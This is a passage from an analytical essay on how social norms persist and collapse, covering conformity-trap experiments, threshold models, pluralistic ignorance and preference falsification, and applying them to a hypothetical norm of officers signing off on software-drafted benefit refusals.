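These counts come from the 2020 working paper. In a 2021 summary of the published study, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler put the total for the poll and public information at ten of twelve, one more than the working paper. They also report that the share choosing green in the baseline groups never passed 20%, although almost everyone preferred it by the end. They call this a conformity trap. Their 2018 conference presentation, also titled *Social Change and the Conformity Trap*, quotes one participant's explanation, "I didn't want to be the person who starts the change."

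The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. It did less well in the other five, where a threshold of 43% implies that hardly any group should have changed, yet about half did. Andreoni and colleagues say the interventions raised *γ*, by 345% for the poll, but they inferred those increases from the behaviour they were trying to explain. The formula seems to predict the effect of costs and benefits well, but it does poorly when something shifts people's expectations.

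Strong pressure to conform can also make a change more sudden once it begins. *Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) describes a similar experiment in which an unpopular opinion gradually became the majority's. When the reward for conformity was low, behaviour changed gradually, with long periods of open disagreement. When the reward was high, the change started late and finished quickly.

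These results suggest how the sign-off norm could outlast the officers' support for it. Suppose the agency's software improves until 96 of the 100 officers would rather let refusals go out unsigned, and all 100 know it. If the first to stop signing would face severe disapproval, all of them might go on signing. This is an inference from a game about colours, which differs from the office in at least two ways. Players lost nothing by changing if everyone else did too. The game also affected no outsiders, whereas a norm that officers no longer want may still protect claimants.

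The game also penalized players who stayed with blue, and the penalty grew as green spread, so the threshold could never exceed 50%. But an officer who has stopped signing has little reason to reproach one who still signs. If only those who broke the norm were penalized, the baseline threshold would be 1 − √(*b*/*p*), or about 64% instead of 43%. An unwanted norm of sign-off might be even harder to dislodge than blue was.

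### Why people punished a change they wanted

In the condition where players set the penalty, each chose whether a partner with a different colour would lose 1, 4 or 7 points for every player on the other side. Anyone who wanted the group to move to green could have chosen 1. But according to the 2017 draft, among players still choosing blue, those who privately preferred green set an average penalty of 3.12, slightly above the 2.74 set by those who preferred blue, though the difference was not statistically significant. Average penalties also rose during the game, even as more players wanted to change. Under the formula, the average penalty would have had to fall to about 1.75 to lower the threshold to 35%.

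Andreoni and colleagues attribute this resistance to the losses everyone suffers when an attempt at change fails. A player who prefers green but expects the group to stay with blue loses points whenever she meets someone experimenting with green. She wants the whole group to switch, but until it does, she wants the experiments to stop. Players who had just suffered a large penalty were especially likely to raise the penalty they set for others. At first, people who preferred blue punished deviation. People who preferred green then joined in, and the penalties kept the group on blue even after hardly anyone wanted it.

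Officers might do the same. An officer who would welcome the end of sign-off could still be angry with the first colleague to switch on the unsigned setting, because a batch of unsigned refusals might bring an audit on the whole team. In the restraint model, *s* would stay high even after officers stopped believing in the norm. Their disapproval of delegation would then be poor evidence that they value human judgement. Researchers could test for this by asking each officer whether she would want to keep signing if all her colleagues were ready to stop on the same day.

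The players who did try to start a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others. Even when the change succeeded, most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Promising a reward to four of the players who had chosen the winning colour longest led to more early attempts, but only three of six groups changed, probably because the reward did not help the slightly more cautious players who had to join next. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* presents a model in which people who always oppose the status quo can help a group out of a conformity trap. They can also help the group return to the old choice if it becomes better again, so such officers would not be reliable allies of either side.

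Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts, presumably because would-be leaders quickly learned how isolated they were. By analogy, a monthly report showing that 98% of refusals carried a signature might help preserve sign-off. The same report could speed up the norm's collapse once the figure began to fall.

### What a poll can release

The poll asked players which colour they would like the group to choose in the coming rounds. By then, about 75% were expected to prefer green, but according to the 2018 presentation only 51% voted for it on average. Evidently, some players who preferred green voted against it to avoid the upheaval of changing. Green won a majority in two of the six polls, tied in two and lost in two. Since five groups changed, at least three did so without a majority vote for green.

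Players already knew roughly how many others preferred green, but they did not know when anyone would act on that preference. The poll gave them a shared moment to try acting on it. Public information about preferences in other groups probably worked similarly, by making players more confident that others were ready to act.

A staff survey could likewise end human sign-off in an office where support for it had already faded, even if only half the officers said they wanted to stop. This too is an inference. The players knew from the start that the poll was coming and chose colours immediately afterwards, whereas a routine survey whose results appeared months later would give officers no obvious day to act. A survey could also strengthen the norm if it showed that most officers still believed in it.

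### When people differ too much to tip

In the colour game, almost everyone eventually wanted the same thing, but Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, modelled populations whose members keep disagreeing. Their example was female genital cutting, which many families continue partly because they expect other families to want cut wives for their sons. A campaign that persuades some families to stop may lead others to follow. Efferson and colleagues call this indirect effect a spillover.

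If every family would abandon the practice once the same share of others had, persuading slightly more than that share would end it. When this threshold varies between families, as in Granovetter's model, there may be no tipping point, even if every family would follow a large enough majority. Some people also respond only weakly to what others do. As such people become more common, the two stable outcomes move closer together until they merge into one lasting mix of families who keep the practice and families who don't.

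Campaigns often begin with the people most open to change, but this can waste effort on those who would have followed anyway. Suppose a software supplier wants the agency's 100 officers to stop signing. Twenty of them would stop once 15 colleagues had stopped, another 30 would need 30 colleagues to stop first, and the other 50 would need 50. The supplier persuades 20 officers to stop permanently.

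If the supplier persuades the 20 most willing officers to stop, nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least 30 to stop. If it persuades 20 at random, it wins over, on average, four of the most willing, six from the middle group and ten of the most reluctant. The other 16 willing officers then follow, bringing the total to 36. That is enough for the rest of the middle group to follow, which makes 60, and then everyone else stops. Everyone also stops if the supplier persuades 20 of the most reluctant.

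But reluctant people are harder to persuade. Efferson and colleagues cite an experiment in 122 Sudanese communities in which the participants who most favoured cutting were least likely to respond. Suppose the supplier can persuade all of the willing officers it approaches, half of the middle group and a fifth of the most reluctant.

| Officers approached | Final number not signing if all agree | Final number if reluctant officers often refuse |
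|---|---|---|
| 20 most willing | 20 | 20 |
| 20 at random | 100 | 9 |
| 20 most reluctant | 100 | 4 |

In the last column, approaching the willing officers changes the most behaviour but still produces no spillover. Efferson and colleagues' advice to target a random sample concerns spillovers, and a campaign with a weak message might do better to ignore it.

Researchers simulated 121 distributions of thresholds and campaigns that targeted 10% to 50% of the population. The initial distribution mattered far more than whom the campaign targeted. Spillovers were always large when most people were already open to change and almost absent when most were opposed. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion using another threshold model, in which the same intervention could tip a norm, have little effect or cause a backlash.

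Friendships between like-minded people usually reduced spillovers further. A little clustering could help a small campaign take hold in one part of the population, but stronger clustering kept the change from spreading beyond it. A random sample again did best because it put some converts in every cluster.

Trials of the unsigned setting would probably rely on volunteers, who are likely to be enthusiasts. If the model applies, such a trial could run for years without the setting spreading. Assigning the setting to randomly chosen teams would threaten the norm more, at least if those teams kept using it. Under the model, there is also reason to doubt that a sudden flip will happen if most teams have long contained both officers who sign and officers who don't, because social influence has had plenty of time to push them one way or the other and has not done so.

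### When the choice becomes a party badge

Efferson and colleagues also modelled two groups whose members sometimes copy their own group and sometimes do the opposite of the other. If the tendency to do the opposite is strong enough, the population can settle into two stable traditions, with one group largely keeping the practice and the other largely abandoning it. The researchers cite Kenya's Meru district as a historical example of identity overriding a rule. A council of local leaders banned cutting there in 1956, but the council was widely seen as serving the colonial authorities, and thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years.

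In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues tested the effect of group identity around the 2020 US elections. Their analysis covered 805 people in 68 online groups. Each group began with 12 members, all Democrats or all Republicans, though they weren't told this. In each round, randomly paired members chose between two options, and each earned 200 points if they matched and 50 if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers offered about half its members 350 points for choosing the alternative, whatever their partners did. The others' payoffs stayed the same, so they had a reason to switch only if enough of their partners did.

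Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, and the rest chose between an image of a triumphant Trump and one of a triumphant Biden. The images had no effect on the payoffs. Every Republican group that saw them settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden, faster than the other groups settled on a symbol. The intervention then paid people to choose the other side's image.

| Share choosing the alternative in the last round | Symbols | Political images |
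|---|---|---|
| Players offered 350 points | 94% | 66% |
| Players whose payoffs stayed the same | 76% | 22% |

Spillovers averaged 69% of the maximum possible with symbols, but with political images the average was slightly below zero and not statistically distinguishable from it. About a third of the players who were offered more money for the alternative turned it down in the last round, giving up at least 150 points, worth $1.50 if that round counted towards their pay. The groups with political images did not keep their old norm either, but remained divided, and partners often lost points by failing to match. Players who felt more hostile to the other party were less likely to switch, and announcing the election result made no detectable difference on average.

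The images may have had such a strong effect partly because the experiment took place during an unusually bitter election. The experiment also lasted at most 45 rounds, so the divided groups might eventually have settled. Still, the two treatments differed only in a pair of pictures, which suggests that a practice could become much harder to change if people came to associate it with a political party.

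If one party made human sign-off part of its identity and the other championed delegation, news that the second party's officials had stopped signing might make the first party's officials more determined to continue. Sign-off could then survive in places the first party governs and disappear in places the second governs. If a national survey found half of all agencies still signing, that could reflect two settled camps, neither close to a tipping point. The prediction that only one group would keep the norm comes from Efferson and colleagues' model. Ehret and colleagues found resistance in groups from both parties, because each was being paid to choose its opponents' image, and they never put the two parties in the same group.

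## Do norms outside the laboratory tip or change gradually?

The experiments show that groups can tip under conditions that researchers chose. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only measurements over time, and several kinds of change produce a curve that starts flat, turns steep and flattens again. A good joke spreads this way, but it has no tipping point because one person can start it spreading. A legislature can produce an even steeper curve by changing the law on a set date.

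### What would count as evidence

*Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) reviews how researchers define tipping points and identifies the four most common features: more than one stable state, an abrupt change, feedback that drives the change from within, and limited reversibility. A steep curve is therefore not enough to show that a norm tipped. The data should show a discontinuity, such as similar communities with very different levels of compliance and few communities in between. There should be two stable states, so that communities near either extreme stay there while those in the middle soon move. The change should also reinforce itself, with people changing because others had, rather than because they all read the same news or received the same software.

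Influence between people can die out instead of reinforcing itself. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues describe its strength in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* with a number, *g*, the amount of further change that each unit of change produces. Suppose ten officers stop signing. If *g* is 0.8, eight colleagues follow them, then about six, then five, and the total who stop never exceeds 50. If *g* is 1.2, the next groups to follow number about 12, 14 and 17, and the process continues until no officers are still signing.

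### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Many aid programmes have treated female genital cutting as a convention that could tip. This theory drew on the rapid end of footbinding in China. According to it, families continue the practice so that their daughters can marry, and cutting should collapse once enough families in a community publicly stop together.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues turned the theory into a simple model and tested it in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (2015). In the model, a marriage brings a family a benefit *b* only if both families have the same practice, and cutting causes a loss *c*. If a share *p* of families cut, cutting is worth *bp* − *c* and not cutting is worth *b*(1 − *p*). Cutting is the better choice only when *p* is greater than (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, cutting spreads to every family when more than 60% cut, and disappears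 when fewer do. The model therefore predicts that communities will have cutting rates near 0% or 100%.

Earlier estimates of cutting relied on asking parents, who might hide the practice from officials. Efferson and colleagues looked for physical evidence instead. In the Sudanese state of Gezira, families usually have their daughters cut by the summer before school starts, at age six. They put henna on a girl's feet for the occasion and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for several weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers visited one school in each of 45 communities and took pictures of the new pupils' feet. At the usual medical examination, doctors also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term for cutting. Together, the photographs and the girls' answers covered about 2,300 girls.

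The rates ran from low to high without a gap. One community reached 100%, and all the others were well inside the extremes. The researchers compared three statistical models: that all communities were alike, that there were two types, and that each community was different. The model in which every community differed received almost all the statistical weight, and the one with two types received less than a ten-billionth.

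A community could contain two separate marriage markets, one where every family cuts its daughters and one where no family does. To check, Efferson and colleagues gave 2,260 adults a timed test of how readily they associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster near neutral. Apparently, families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who didn't.

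Measurements from a single season can't show whether a community has a lasting mix or is halfway through a collapse. But a self-reinforcing collapse should pass through the middle quickly, so it's unlikely that 44 of 45 communities would be there at the same time.

### Replies to the Sudan study

One reply is that the study tested the wrong kind of coordination. *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting* (Wander and Shell-Duncan, 2020), a study of Senegal and The Gambia, describes the coordination model in terms of severe social penalties for uncut women, which need not come from the marriage market. In a 2011 study of the same region, Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues found that marriage was often not the main concern. Being cut showed other women that a girl respected her elders and belonged in their company. This pressure could operate within circles of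 women that don't match village boundaries. Anyone making this reply would still have to explain why attitudes in Gezira formed one cluster.

Another reply is that people influence one another but don't all respond to that influence alike. In Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point*, a researcher who studied five generations of women reports that almost every household had its own threshold for giving up cutting. Efferson's later (2020) model of varied thresholds also allows a mix of practices to last. *The Seduction of Applied Conformity*, by Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, stresses that local variety does not rule out social influence. The Sudan study is therefore strong evidence against a single shared tipping point, but it leaves open how much families affect one another.

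In *Social tipping our way*, Efferson, Ehret and colleagues (2024) gave the 12 members of each laboratory group different thresholds for switching, from 26% to 92%. They let the group settle on one of two options, then paid some members to switch. Paying the four most reluctant members led most of the others to follow, but paying the four most willing left the group divided for the remaining 25 rounds.

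### Two centuries of spelling

Books provide a much longer record of changing conventions. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) traced 2,541 changes in English and Spanish through about five million texts published between 1800 and 2008. Some changes followed a ruling by the Royal Spanish Academy, the official authority on Spanish. Others followed the advice of American dictionaries, and the rest spread without effective direction.

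In their model, a small share of writers always uses the same form. Some of the others follow the authority each year, and the rest choose each form in proportion to how often they see it in print.

| Source of the change | Example | Number of changes | Uncommitted writers who follow the authority each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy ruling | *quando* to *cuando* ("when") | 23 | 20% |
| Dictionaries | *centre* to *center* | 900 | 2% |
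| No effective authority | *rubbish* to *garbage* | 1,618 | 0.3% or less |

The percentages are estimates that make the model fit the books. Under these estimates, a spelling that already appeared half the time would reach 80% four to five years after an Academy ruling, but would need about 70 years if only dictionaries supported it. One of the undirected changes was a shift between two equivalent endings for the Spanish past subjunctive. The ending *-ra* took two centuries to rise from about 20% of uses to about 80%.

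The Academy's changes were the steepest but the least like tipping, because the pressure came from outside. The 1954 change also took about as long as the 1815 one, although the later sample contained nearly 60 times as many words. The slow changes did not need a tipping point either. Writers who copy what they read reproduce the existing mixture of forms, so copying alone favours neither form. The ending *-ra* became more common because its users tended to use nothing else, while people who preferred *-se* sometimes used both. In the model, even a tiny committed group raises its form's share a little every year, whereas in the naming game a group that is too small makes almost no progress for a very long time.

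Amato and colleagues included only changes that had succeeded, so their data can't show how often a committed group failed. Writers also lose little by changing a spelling, so the findings may not apply to norms with higher stakes. Still, the comparison suggests checking whether an institution authorised the change before calling any collapse of sign-off a tipping point. If a ministry authorised unsigned refusals on 1 March and signatures vanished by June, the ministry's decision would be enough to explain the change.

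Averages can also hide sudden changes. American spellings overtook British ones in American books at different times across the two centuries, and *behavior* did so almost a century before *behaviors*. Even if each word had switched suddenly, the average across 900 words would have risen slowly.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

American opinion on same-sex marriage is a popular example of a norm that tipped. Milkoreit and colleagues mention it as a possible tipping point with purely social causes. Andreoni and colleagues cite it as a rapid change that was nearly impossible to anticipate. They point to 2013, when the Supreme Court was hearing two marriage cases and a red equals sign replaced more than 15 million profile pictures on social media. In their account, each visible supporter made it easier for the next person to show support.

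American support for same-sex marriage appears to have risen gradually. Gallup recorded support of 27% in 1996, 42% in 2004, 40% in 2009, 53% in 2011, 60% in May 2015 and 71% in 2023. The rise between 2009 and 2011 looks most like a sudden jump, but support slipped back to 50% in 2012. From 1996 to 2015, it rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year.

Many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14% of all adults said they had switched to supporting it, and about a third of these said it was because they knew someone gay. Baunach concluded in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010* (2012) that most of the change in those years came from people revising their opinions. This process can reinforce itself, because gay people may be more willing to come out among supporters, and knowing them then leads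 more people to support same-sex marriage.

Norms can change without tipping as younger generations replace older ones. Pew found in 2013 that 70% of adults born after 1980 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 31% of those born between 1928 and 1945. If young adults replaced 1.5% of the adult population each year, and the people they replaced had the older group's views, support would rise by about 0.6 points a year without anybody changing their mind. This rough calculation suggests that replacement explains a substantial minority of the rise in support.

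Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, and on 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to do so, which immediately changed the law in the states that still had bans. Tankard and Paluck (2017) tracked people's views before and after the ruling and found that it led them to think other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage but did not measurably change their own attitudes. In Bicchieri's terms, the ruling seems to have shifted normative expectations without shifting personal beliefs.

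The evidence for national tipping is weak. The polls show neither a lasting jump nor two stable states, and support kept rising at a similar pace after the ruling. However, the polls measure what people tell an interviewer, and the tipping account is more plausible for what people said openly among friends. Particular families, churches or workplaces could each have tipped in a different year, and a national average would have shown this as gradual change, as it would with the American spellings. Testing this would require repeated surveys of the same small groups, including questions about what members think the others believe.

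### Is "tipping point" overused?

Milkoreit and colleagues worried that the popularity of the term "tipping point" was making different things look alike. They found 23 features in the definitions they collected. None of the social science papers among the 71 they read closely actively used bifurcation theory, the mathematics of sudden qualitative change from which the scientific concept comes. In *Principles for a Case Study Approach to Social Tipping Points*, Hodbod, Milkoreit and colleagues added that the field had "yet to present convincing empirical case studies of social tipping", which they blamed largely on a lack of suitable methods.

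In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) doubt that the concept of a social tipping point is useful. Researchers now apply it to electric cars, food waste and the breakdown of social cohesion, and sometimes to thresholds that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. Kopp and colleagues argue that large social changes that seem abrupt often grow out of events over several decades, and that crediting only the last one hides the role of the others. Even the original example, white families leaving American neighbourhoods, is in dispute because some of the evidence does not fit the model.

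Defenders of the concept of social tipping points have conceded a good deal. Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit, use the term only for changes with self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They therefore exclude the spread of smartphones, which had network effects and locked people in but lacked a sharp threshold. They also reject the idea that there is a single critical number. The point at which electric cars take off, for example, depends on their price, range and charging stations, the price of petrol, government incentives and what the neighbours drive, and a change in any of these moves the threshold for the others.

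Treating the threshold as dependent on conditions describes real thresholds better, and it agrees with the restraint model, where the tipping point moves with *g* and *s*. But it also makes claims of tipping harder to refute, because if a norm survives a predicted collapse, defenders of the claim can always say that some other condition moved the threshold. Researchers can test the claim only if they name the conditions and the expected threshold in advance.

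### Sudden and slow declines in sign-off

Human sign-off is most likely to decline abruptly where officers have similar thresholds, can see one another's choices and face strong disapproval for not signing, which weakens as others stop signing. Officers recruited for similar age and training might have similar thresholds, and displaying everyone's unsigned refusals on a shared screen would let them see one another's choices. According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, tipping is also easier when most people have low thresholds and the new behaviour places little burden on them, as the unsigned setting does.

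The speed of technical change could matter too. Abrams and colleagues describe systems that survive a gradual change but tip when the same change comes faster than they can adjust. If the agency's software became much more accurate over ten years, managers could introduce audits and decide which refusals still needed a person. If the same improvement came in one update, officers might start sending refusals out unsigned before anyone had agreed on a safeguard.

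Slow change could also look sudden afterwards. Suppose 100 officers sign files, and the number who read each file before signing falls by five a year, from 95 to 15 over 16 years. The agency then drops the signature requirement, and within a month only 15 officers still sign. The signature records show a sudden fall from 100 to 15, but most officers had stopped exercising judgement years earlier. A survey taken only every ten years would give the same impression, as would a newspaper that dated the end of human judgement to the day of the announcement. A rule imposed from above can also disappear as quickly as it came. Some schools and employers lifted their bans on AI tools this way, although those bans concerned use and not final authority.

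Comparing offices would help to separate these possibilities. The table gives the results researchers might expect from 45 benefits offices with the same software.

| Evidence | Sign-off tips | Officers change gradually | A ministry ends sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share signing in each office | Mostly near 0% or 100% | Spread across the range | Falls everywhere on the same date |
| Several non-signers transfer in | A few offices collapse and most barely change | Small changes in many offices | Little change before the order |
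| The backlog that tempted officers ends | Collapsed offices stay collapsed | Some officers resume signing | No change unless the ministry reverses the order |

The transfers would be the best evidence of self-reinforcement, especially if managers assigned them at random, because the newcomers would change what officers saw around them without changing the software or the rules. Researchers would also need to check a sample of files for signs that someone had read them, starting well before any decline.

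## How can a norm outlast private belief in it and then collapse?

People can keep following a norm after most of them have privately turned against it. Comparing offices could therefore show how many officers sign and how many read the files, but not how many still believe in signing. In the colour game, players knew roughly how many others wanted a change. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to guess how many do, and they often guess wrong.

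### Mistaken beliefs and false statements

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people misjudge what most others privately think. Preference falsification occurs when someone responds to perceived social pressure by publicly expressing a preference she does not hold. Suppose 70 of the 100 officers privately think that human sign-off wastes time. If each of them believes that hardly anyone agrees with her, the office has pluralistic ignorance. If they also praise sign-off at staff meetings because they feel pressure to, they are falsifying their preferences.

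Either can occur without the other. The officers might never discuss sign-off, and each might take her colleagues' signatures as a sign that they believe in it. Nearly everyone would then be wrong about what the others believe, even though nobody had lied. Or all 70 might know the others are pretending, and keep pretending themselves because the manager punishes whoever stops first.

More often, insincere praise and mistaken beliefs about what others think reinforce each other. An officer who insincerely praises sign-off gives her colleagues false evidence about what officers think. They conclude that support is strong, expect trouble if they disagree, and praise it too. Their praise then strengthens her own mistaken belief that they support it.

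Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, argue that norms sustained by hidden preferences and norms sustained by pluralistic ignorance change at different speeds. People who have been hiding their preferences can abandon a norm quickly, because they only have to stop pretending. Pluralistic ignorance tends to fade slowly, as people come across accurate information at different times, unless a credible source reaches most of them at once. Ross and Wang are thinking mainly of mistakes about what other people do, such as how much students drink. In an office with both problems, the speed would presumably depend on how accurate information spread.

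### Students and alcohol

In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published the best-known studies of pluralistic ignorance, which were about drinking at Princeton University. They asked students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, students rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. If they answered honestly, then as a group they overestimated how comfortable other students were. Everyone could see the heavy drinking at parties, but few could see other students' doubts about it.

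Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. The men's private attitudes moved towards what they believed the norm was, while the women's showed no comparable shift. Students who thought their views were unusual felt more alienated from campus life.

The result for men suggests that a norm can gain private support it had lost or never had. If officers who pretend to value sign-off gradually come to value it, the norm becomes less likely to collapse, and there is no longer a hidden majority of doubters to expose. But one semester on one campus is weak evidence for this, and the men may simply have got used to student life.

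### Saudi husbands

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew about half of the others in his session. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then rewarded participants for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

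Half of the men, chosen at random, learned the true number for their session. Every participant then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of them, again at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

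| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signs his wife up for the app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applies for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife has an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chooses the survey job in malls | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turns up for the survey job in malls | 15% | 26% |

The wives of informed men were also more likely to have a job outside the home, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

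Among men who had underestimated support, the information raised sign-ups from 21% to about 33%. It made no difference to the other men, 31% of whom signed up without it. So the correction seems to have worked by changing what men believed about one another, not just by reminding them of the subject. In a further survey, men who rarely discussed the question with male friends and relatives misjudged others' views by far the most.

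Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in the national survey to check whether the men had merely told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Some men read a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included women working outside the home. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the level of support without revealing any man's answer. It came to 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

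People can think women should be allowed to work without liking the consequences. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. A survey about AI could mislead in the same way if it asked only whether software should be allowed to help with decisions.

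### Sixty countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, asked 66,214 people in 60 countries similar questions. In every country, most people thought women should be free to work outside the home, but people underestimated that support. Average support was 91.3%, and the average guess was 20.6 percentage points too low. People underestimated men's support by 28.6 points and women's by 13.1.

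In 40 countries, people underestimated support for giving women priority when hiring for leadership positions, but in 20 others, mostly countries with greater gender equality, they overestimated it. In Poland, the average guess was 20.1 points too high.

Some of these errors may mostly reflect uncertainty. If half the respondents knew that support was about 91% and the other half had no idea and said 50%, the average guess would be about 20 points too low. Guessing 50% would also overstate support for unpopular policies. But uncertainty alone can't explain why people misjudged men's support so much more than women's, since the true figures were only about six points apart. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues attribute the overall pattern mainly to people giving too much weight to minority views and exaggerating the differences between men and women.

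*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while the average guesses of that support were between 37% and 43%. The guesses clustered around 25% as well as 50%, so many people believed that supporters were a small minority, rather than simply being unsure.

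### What people say in public

The economist Timur Kuran developed a theory of how hidden opposition can bring down a government, and the same reasoning applies to a norm. As Ross and Wang summarise it, someone deciding what to say in public has three kinds of utility, or benefit, to consider:

- Intrinsic utility is what she would gain from the outcome itself, such as the hours she would save if the office dropped sign-off.
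- Reputational utility is what she gains or loses through other people's reactions to what she says.
- Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) leaves intrinsic utility out of the calculation because one citizen's statement has almost no effect on who governs a country. That assumption is weaker in an office of 100, where a respected officer's objection might change the practice.

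In the model, each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (keep the old order) and 1 (replace it), but publicly joins one camp or the other. Each camp rewards its members more as it grows. Suppose full agreement from colleagues is worth 10 to an officer, and complete honesty is worth 5. If she expects a share *S* of her colleagues to speak against sign-off, she will do so too when

10*S* + 5*x* > 10(1 − *S*) + 5(1 − *x*),

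which means when *S* is greater than 0.75 − 0.5*x*. The table gives her threshold for different private preferences, and adds an officer who values honesty three times as much. All the numbers are invented.

| Private preference (*x*) | Threshold if honesty is worth 5 | Threshold if honesty is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wants to keep sign-off) | 75% | Never speaks against it |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
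| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 (wants to end sign-off) | 25% | Speaks first |

An officer who values honesty at 5 and whose private view moves from 0.5 to 1 halves her threshold, from 50% to 25%. But if only 5% of her colleagues are speaking against sign-off, she goes on praising it, so nobody can tell that the norm has become more fragile. The top row shows that falsification can also continue after a collapse, in the opposite direction. An officer who still believes in sign-off will criticise it once more than three-quarters of her colleagues do, unless she cares a great deal about honesty.

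### Why nobody saw 1989 coming

The political scientist Daniel Drezner was in East Berlin in the autumn of 1989 and saw no sign that the regime was in trouble (Drezner 2014). The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, estimated that Leipzig had only a few hundred activists. Mass protests grew out of a weekly prayer vigil in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened in November.

Kuran argued in *Now out of Never* (1991) that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. The Stasi's estimate may have been roughly right as a count of people who would protest when almost nobody else did, but it was little help in predicting how many would join a crowd of 10,000. Ordinary citizens knew even less. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) notes that both Kuran and the political scientist Susanne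 Lohmann stressed how little people in authoritarian states knew about one another's beliefs.

Even a perfect poll of private opinion would not have predicted when the collapse would come, because each person's threshold also depends on how much she fears disapproval and values honesty. Granovetter's two-crowd example showed how much a single threshold can matter. Citizens might not have known their own thresholds until they saw crowds forming.

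Being at the centre of events does not seem to help people foresee a collapse. Kuran recounts that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, publicly predicted the Shah's fall but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

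### Can anyone test a theory of surprises?

Critics can object that Kuran's theory fits any outcome. It can explain a regime's sudden fall by people's hidden opposition, and its survival by their not yet having reached their thresholds. The speed of a change alone does not show that people had been hiding their views. Ross and Wang include the turn towards same-sex marriage among the changes the theory can explain, but support in Gallup's polls rose over two decades, and many people said they had changed their minds.

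Kuran has claimed that because preference falsification is widespread, more revolutions will inevitably come as surprises. In 1995, he argued that anyone could refute this claim by producing a theory that predicts when revolutions will happen. This is a weak test, because even if everyone spoke honestly, revolutions would be hard to predict if they depended on foreign pressure or on a few generals' decisions.

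Kuran's choice of cases is another weakness. He restricted the 1989 paper to revolutions that nobody had anticipated, and compared this with medical research into why seemingly healthy people die of heart attacks. But medical researchers also need to examine people who did not have heart attacks. A study of revolutions would likewise need to examine governments that lasted although most people privately hated them, and governments that fell after years of open public hostility.

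In the theory's favour, Kuran published it in April 1989, before the collapse in Eastern Europe, so he did not design it to fit that collapse, though he did not forecast it either. Researchers can also test parts of the theory before a norm collapses. They can measure the gap between private and public opinion with secret ballots or list experiments. They can also correct people's beliefs about what others think and see whether behaviour changes, as it did in Saudi Arabia.

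The crucial evidence about individuals in 1989 is still missing. A historian who stood in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague wrote in The New York Review of Books that scholars had since learned much about high politics but little about what moved the crowds. *Explaining the Unexpected* (Walters and Howard, 2014) argues that it is unfair to expect political scientists to predict such events, but that trends in the discipline left them badly prepared even to explain them.

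Surprises are likely where people hide their views, but "inevitable" is too strong. People who secretly oppose a norm may never learn that they are the majority, or may change their minds first. If an agency found that most of its officers secretly wanted to end sign-off, it would know that the norm was vulnerable, but not whether or when it would fall.

### When beliefs lag behind attitudes

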